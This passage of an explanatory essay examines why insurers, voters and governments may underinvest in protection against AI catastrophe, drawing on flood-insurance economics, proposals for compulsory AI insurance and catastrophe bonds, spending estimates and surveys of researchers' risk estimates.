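where the surplus is the insurer's own capital and α* is the highest chance of ruin that it will accept.

Suppose an insurer has $50 million of capital and sells 1,000 policies of $100,000 each against a flood with a 1% yearly chance, at the $1,430 premium from the first example. The policies are profitable on average whether the houses flood independently or all at once. If they flood independently, ruin would take more than 500 claims in one year, which will practically never happen. If one flood would hit every house, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $100 million, about twice what it has. European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep the yearly chance of ruin to at most 1 in 200. To meet that standard, this insurer must stop at 507 policies or charge about $50,000 for each of the 1,000.

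In California, for example, a 1985 law made companies that sold home insurance offer earthquake cover too. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, many more homeowners wanted earthquake cover, and insurers decided they could not risk selling more. Because the law did not let them offer home insurance alone, 90% of insurers restricted new home policies or stopped selling them. In 1996 the state set up its own earthquake insurer.

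AI poses a similar problem because many businesses depend on a handful of models, and a fault in one could produce thousands of claims at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mainly insurers' public statements. It finds that insurers are sorting AI risks by type. Some cover losses from a model's errors or from fraud that uses faked video, while others exclude AI altogether. Leung and colleagues regard the failure of a widely shared model as the only truly new limit on what insurers can cover.

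Much of the insurance industry is preparing to withdraw from covering AI risks. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. A few specialist insurers sell AI cover, but their limits reach only $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a copyright case, which was an ordinary lawsuit and well short of a catastrophe.

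The exclusions also affect businesses that only use AI, which may resemble the uninsured homeowner more closely than developers do. In November 2026, Lucas warned insurance brokers in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked their cover. Checking takes time, and a business that has never had an AI claim may see little reason to do it. For developers, cover is in short supply, so going uninsured is poor evidence of neglect.

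### Compulsory insurance, bonds and their critics

Trout's proposed law would apply only to a few leading developers and to named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover and could not use a captive insurer. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars, and to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year if insurers were willing to sell that much.

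To get round the refusal, Trout would have the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they failed to, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover jointly. The 2026 summary puts more emphasis on a voluntary mutual and treats compulsion as a fallback. Trout accepts that a mutual with a handful of members would not spread the risk far, but it would give competitors a reason to inspect one another and to pay for safety research together. No insurer can pay out after human extinction, but Trout expects precautions against lesser disasters to make the worst ones less likely too.

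Catastrophe bonds also add capacity, and the 2001 draft recommends them as a way to relax the safety-first rule. Investors put up money in advance and earn a high return, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. That money goes to the insurer, which the disaster might otherwise ruin.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers issue such bonds themselves. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a large extra return to investors for uncertainty, so a developer would pay 10% to 14% of the sum covered each year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the bonds would provide $350 million to $500 million. That is at most a twentieth of the roughly $10 billion cost of the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, although Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Developers with better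 safety ratings would pay less. Reti co-founded a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile page, *Daniel Reti*, so he has a commercial interest in the proposal.

The event that would trigger a bond's payout is hard to define. Waiting for a court to award damages could take years, while an automatic trigger, such as an AI system gaining access to a set amount of resources, might go off when no catastrophe had happened. AI shares would also probably fall when the bond paid out, so investors would want a higher return for the risk. Bonds also don't correct a developer's own neglect, since a developer that ignores catastrophe has no reason to issue one. Reti and Weil suggest that regulators could make issuing bonds a condition of a licence.

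The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance would make AI much safer. Their paper, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), bases this view on cyber insurance. Insurers had little data on attacks, and it went out of date as attackers changed their methods. They judged customers by questionnaire and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers also did not know which safeguards worked best, partly because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the findings out of the record for fear that a court would see them, which reduced the customer's liability without reducing the danger.

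Trout accepts much of this but thinks even crude prices would help. A premium based on a company's size would still make it costlier to expand quickly, and insurers can refuse to cover anyone who lacks basic safeguards. Such a premium would not reward the safer company, however. Insurers have judged the risks of a new technology well in the past. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while a government report's estimate was once in 20,000. But insurers can overlook rare disasters too. They had hardly considered terrorism before September 2001, or pandemic lockdowns.

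Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer governments to require AI companies to report their risks and incidents. They argue that mandatory reporting of cyberattacks could have begun twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers and other private companies would collect the data.

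## Voters, governments and the cost of paying attention

Governments could require AI companies to report incidents or buy insurance, but voters or officials must first think the risk deserves a law. Long before Trout's article, writers on global catastrophe were using floods to explain why people might not take such risks seriously. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that people treat the worst disaster they remember as the worst that can happen. People used to small floods prepare only for small ones. Where dams stop small floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, so the rare large flood does enough damage to raise the yearly average. Yudkowsky suggested that people may also tend to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has lived through it.

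Yudkowsky did not get this from Kunreuther and Pauly. His *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, both in draft and as the chapter published in 2008, relies on a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates and a 1978 book that Kates co-wrote. A blog version, *Availability*, credits a quotation from Kates about "men on flood plains" to a 1993 article on insurers by Kunreuther and two colleagues, but the 1962 study is the more likely source because of its subject. All three versions explain the neglect by the availability heuristic rather than by search costs.

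That heuristic can also make people worry too much. The same chapter cites research from 1978 in which people greatly overestimated rare causes of death, and a later study that linked such errors to newspaper coverage. Many films show AI wiping people out, so examples come to mind easily even though it has never happened. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that psychologists had not yet run experiments on extinction risks.

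In another passage of the chapter, Yudkowsky points out that doubling the stakes doubles the value of information about them. By that rule, a threat to everyone alive should be among the first things a government looks into, and search costs seem a poor excuse for society as a whole to neglect it.

### How much would be enough

To say that governments prepare too little, we need an estimate of the right amount. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person (about $85,000). As a rough comparison, Americans faced a death rate of about 0.3% from Covid-19 and gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost activity, although Jones does not claim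 that this was the right amount.

How much a government should spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI poses a single 1% risk of extinction, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in this case. On these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

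These inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, which drew the risk from between 0% and 2% and used similarly wide ranges for the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In the rest it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the main case's other assumptions unchanged, the best amount is zero if the risk is below about 0.24%, or 1 in 420. Below that threshold, spending would achieve too little to be worthwhile. The threshold doesn't come from search costs, which Jones's model leaves out.

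Total spending on AI safety is hard to calculate. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in safety research grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion, or 14,000 times as much. The grants were only one program and exclude spending by companies and other agencies, but that other spending would have to be enormous to close the gap.

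Shulman and Thornley also think the government spends far too little, but they allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over a decade. Their figure estimates the cost of a list of projects, whereas Jones calculates what safety would be worth if money kept buying it at an assumed rate. Nobody knows whether there is enough useful work to spend $280 billion a year on. The case that governments spend too little is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the shortfall is very uncertain.

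### Odds that are not tiny

If people neglect AI catastrophe because it falls below their threshold level of concern, they must think it very unlikely, but many AI researchers do not. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh, summarises the largest survey of these researchers. In 2023, the survey asked 2,778 of them about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control over the future. The median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, and between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance at around 10% or higher. Their views may have changed since then, but a similar survey a year earlier also had a median of 5%.

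The philosopher Huw Price thinks critics who dismiss such warnings are making a basic mistake about risk. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People with a threshold level of concern break this rule because they ignore any risk below a certain probability, however large the loss would be. Price's main example is an editorial in *Nature* calling for people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to the harm AI was already doing. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough standard for acceptable risk.

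One objection is that Price's rule would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster terrible enough to outweigh its tiny probability. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general but replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

A threshold level of concern explains little if people believe estimates of 5% or 10%, because most participants in the insurance experiments protected themselves against a 1% risk. But those experiments described the risk of a single play or year, and estimates for AI often cover much longer periods. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over the next century. If that risk is spread evenly, it is about 1 in 950 a year, well below the 1-in-100 risk that many owners in flood zones leave uninsured.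 Someone who thinks one year at a time could accept Ord's figure and still treat the risk as zero. This explanation is less plausible if the danger is near, because a 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year.

People may also have heard the estimates but not believed them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that insurers estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and that no such records exist for extinction by AI. Shulman and Thornley also note that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers changed implausibly with small changes in the questions. A minister who ignores the 5% figure for these reasons distrusts the evidence rather than treating a small risk as zero.

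Price answers that we often have to act on rough estimates. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Its managers were aiming for a 1-in-100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers who were asked afterwards put the chance at about 1 in 100. The case for spending also doesn't require an exact figure. In Jones's main case, some spending is worthwhile at any risk above 0.24%, about a twentieth of the lower survey median. A skeptic has to believe that the researchers overestimate the risk by a factor of about twenty, or that the money would do less good than Jones assumes.

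### The one-cent voter

Most voters have not studied any of this and might never do so. Leigh's explanation is that one person has so little influence over a global risk that they personally gain very little from learning about it in depth.

Suppose a voter, like Jones, values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000. Careful study would show the voter which candidate would eliminate that risk, but a single vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding the election. The study is therefore worth $100,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or one cent, to the voter.

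Leigh's point is about influence, and linking it to Kunreuther and Pauly's search cost is an inference. The link is natural, but it changes the explanation. In the earlier example, a homeowner gained $69 a year by insuring against a 1-in-1,000 loss, because the owner alone decides whether to buy the policy. A single voter has so little influence on what government does that, even facing certain death from AI, they would gain only a dollar from studying the problem, with a life valued at $10 million. No probability of disaster is high enough to make the search worthwhile for the voter, so the rarity of the event no longer explains the neglect.

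The one-cent argument therefore applies to every public issue, including pensions and road repairs. Voters do learn something about those, mostly without effort, by drawing a pension or driving on damaged roads. They learn much less about AI catastrophe from daily life, which could explain why they know less about it than about other issues on which one vote counts for just as little.

The argument also assumes that voters care only about themselves. If all 330 million Americans face the same 1% risk, the total stake is $33 trillion, and a one-in-10-million share of that is $3.3 million. A voter who cared about each stranger's life a thousandth as much as their own would value the study at around $3,300, which would justify a good deal of reading. Both figures are too high, since no candidate can eliminate the risk. But they show that a little concern for others can outweigh the search cost,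 so the explanation depends heavily on voters being selfish.

Search costs explain even less about ministers and senior officials, who have real influence and staff to do the reading. Kunreuther's later work relies on psychology here. According to a Wharton primer (2020) that draws on a book by Robert Meyer and Kunreuther, biases often lead individuals, communities and institutions to invest too little in protection against rare disasters. Uninformed voters may still affect what officials do. Leigh observes that even the most altruistic policymakers face strong pressure to deal with problems that are immediate, local and visible.

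### Underspending without any mistake

Most of Leigh's reasons why governments invest too little would hold even if everyone judged the odds correctly. Every country benefits when one of them makes AI safer, so each is tempted to let others pay. The people with the most to lose from extinction are not yet born and cannot vote. And a government that prevents a disaster cannot point to the disaster that didn't happen, although everyone can see what it spent.

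Shulman and Thornley's calculations suggest that the first two explanations are incomplete, at least for the United States. The two estimate that a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They judge that these measures would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even with cautious assumptions about the value of a life, that reduction would be worth $646 billion to Americans, including about $517 billion to those already alive.

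If that is right, the United States would gain even if no other country contributed and benefits to future people were ignored. Smaller countries have more reason to free-ride, since one with a tenth of the American population would get only about $65 billion of benefit from the same $400 billion program. However, the estimate depends heavily on the 0.1-point reduction, and most of the money would go to preventing pandemics.

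Invisible success is a better explanation, because it can discourage spending even when a country's own living citizens would benefit. Leigh's best example is the coronavirus pandemic. SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika had all shown governments that new diseases could spread quickly, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked enough protective equipment and tests. Some of those governments had surely considered the risk. But officials who stockpile masks get little credit in a year without a pandemic, much as a homeowner feels foolish for having bought flood insurance in a dry year.

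### After an incident

People buy insurance because money will be more useful to them after a loss, but extinction would leave nobody to collect. Even someone who knew the odds of extinction and was terrified by them would pay nothing for insurance against it. Prevention is the only protection worth buying, but most of the evidence from floods is about insurance. The comparison with floods works better for lesser AI disasters, whose survivors could claim compensation and learn from what happened.

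Smaller incidents might then raise concern about AI catastrophe, much as seeing a flood on television led more people in unflooded towns to buy insurance, although their risk had not changed. It is too early to tell from the AI incidents and laws of 2026 whether this is happening. Gallagher found that the rise in insurance take-up after a flood took nine years to disappear, so temporary and lasting concern would look much the same in the first months.

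It would also be hard to tell what caused a rise in concern. One flood barely changes the odds of another, but AI models became much more capable during 2026, so greater concern could be a sensible response to greater danger. When Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments in November, he may have been reacting to incidents, to what the new models could do, or to both. If concern faded while the models kept improving, that would be a clearer sign of the pattern seen with floods.

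A short burst of attention may do more good in politics than in insurance, because a homeowner has to renew a flood policy every year, while a law stays in force until someone repeals it. The federal flood program, a response to Hurricane Betsy, has outlasted most of the policies it has sold. But if Yudkowsky is right that people treat past disasters as an upper limit on future ones, a run of minor AI incidents could persuade them to prepare only for minor ones.

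### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Governments could also try to learn about the risk without waiting for an incident. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The first group would publish each story with the combined estimates before starting the next.

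This is based on an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism. The government once asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues sketch a similar scenario for AI, in which a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway.

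The benefit comes from scenarios that analysts would otherwise have missed. Suppose underwriters estimate that a scenario has a 1-in-200 chance of happening each year and would cause $100 billion in damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year. An analyst with only a 20% chance of thinking of the scenario unaided would, on average, leave out $400 million of that loss. The decision to write another scenario resembles Kunreuther and Pauly's decision to search. Another scenario is worth writing if the better estimates and new ideas for prevention are worth more than the cost of writing and pricing it.

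Once someone has published a scenario, anyone can use it, so most of the search for information has to be done only once. That would help insurers and small governments that could not afford to do the work themselves, but it would do little for the one-cent voter, who would still have to spend an evening reading.

Carpenter and colleagues have set out a mathematical model but have not yet tried the method on AI. Without real catastrophes to compare against, it would be hard to tell whether the underwriters' estimates were any good. The writers might also keep inventing variations on disasters they already knew about. Publishing the stories could give ideas to attackers.

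Vivid stories can also distort judgment. Yudkowsky's chapter describes a study, co-written by Kunreuther, of Wharton business students about to travel to Bangkok. One group would pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, while another would pay $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip, including that flight. A detailed AI scenario might likewise get people past their threshold level of concern by seeming more likely than it is. Carpenter and colleagues' safeguard is to keep the underwriters separate from the writers, so that the underwriters are free to judge a frightening story very unlikely.
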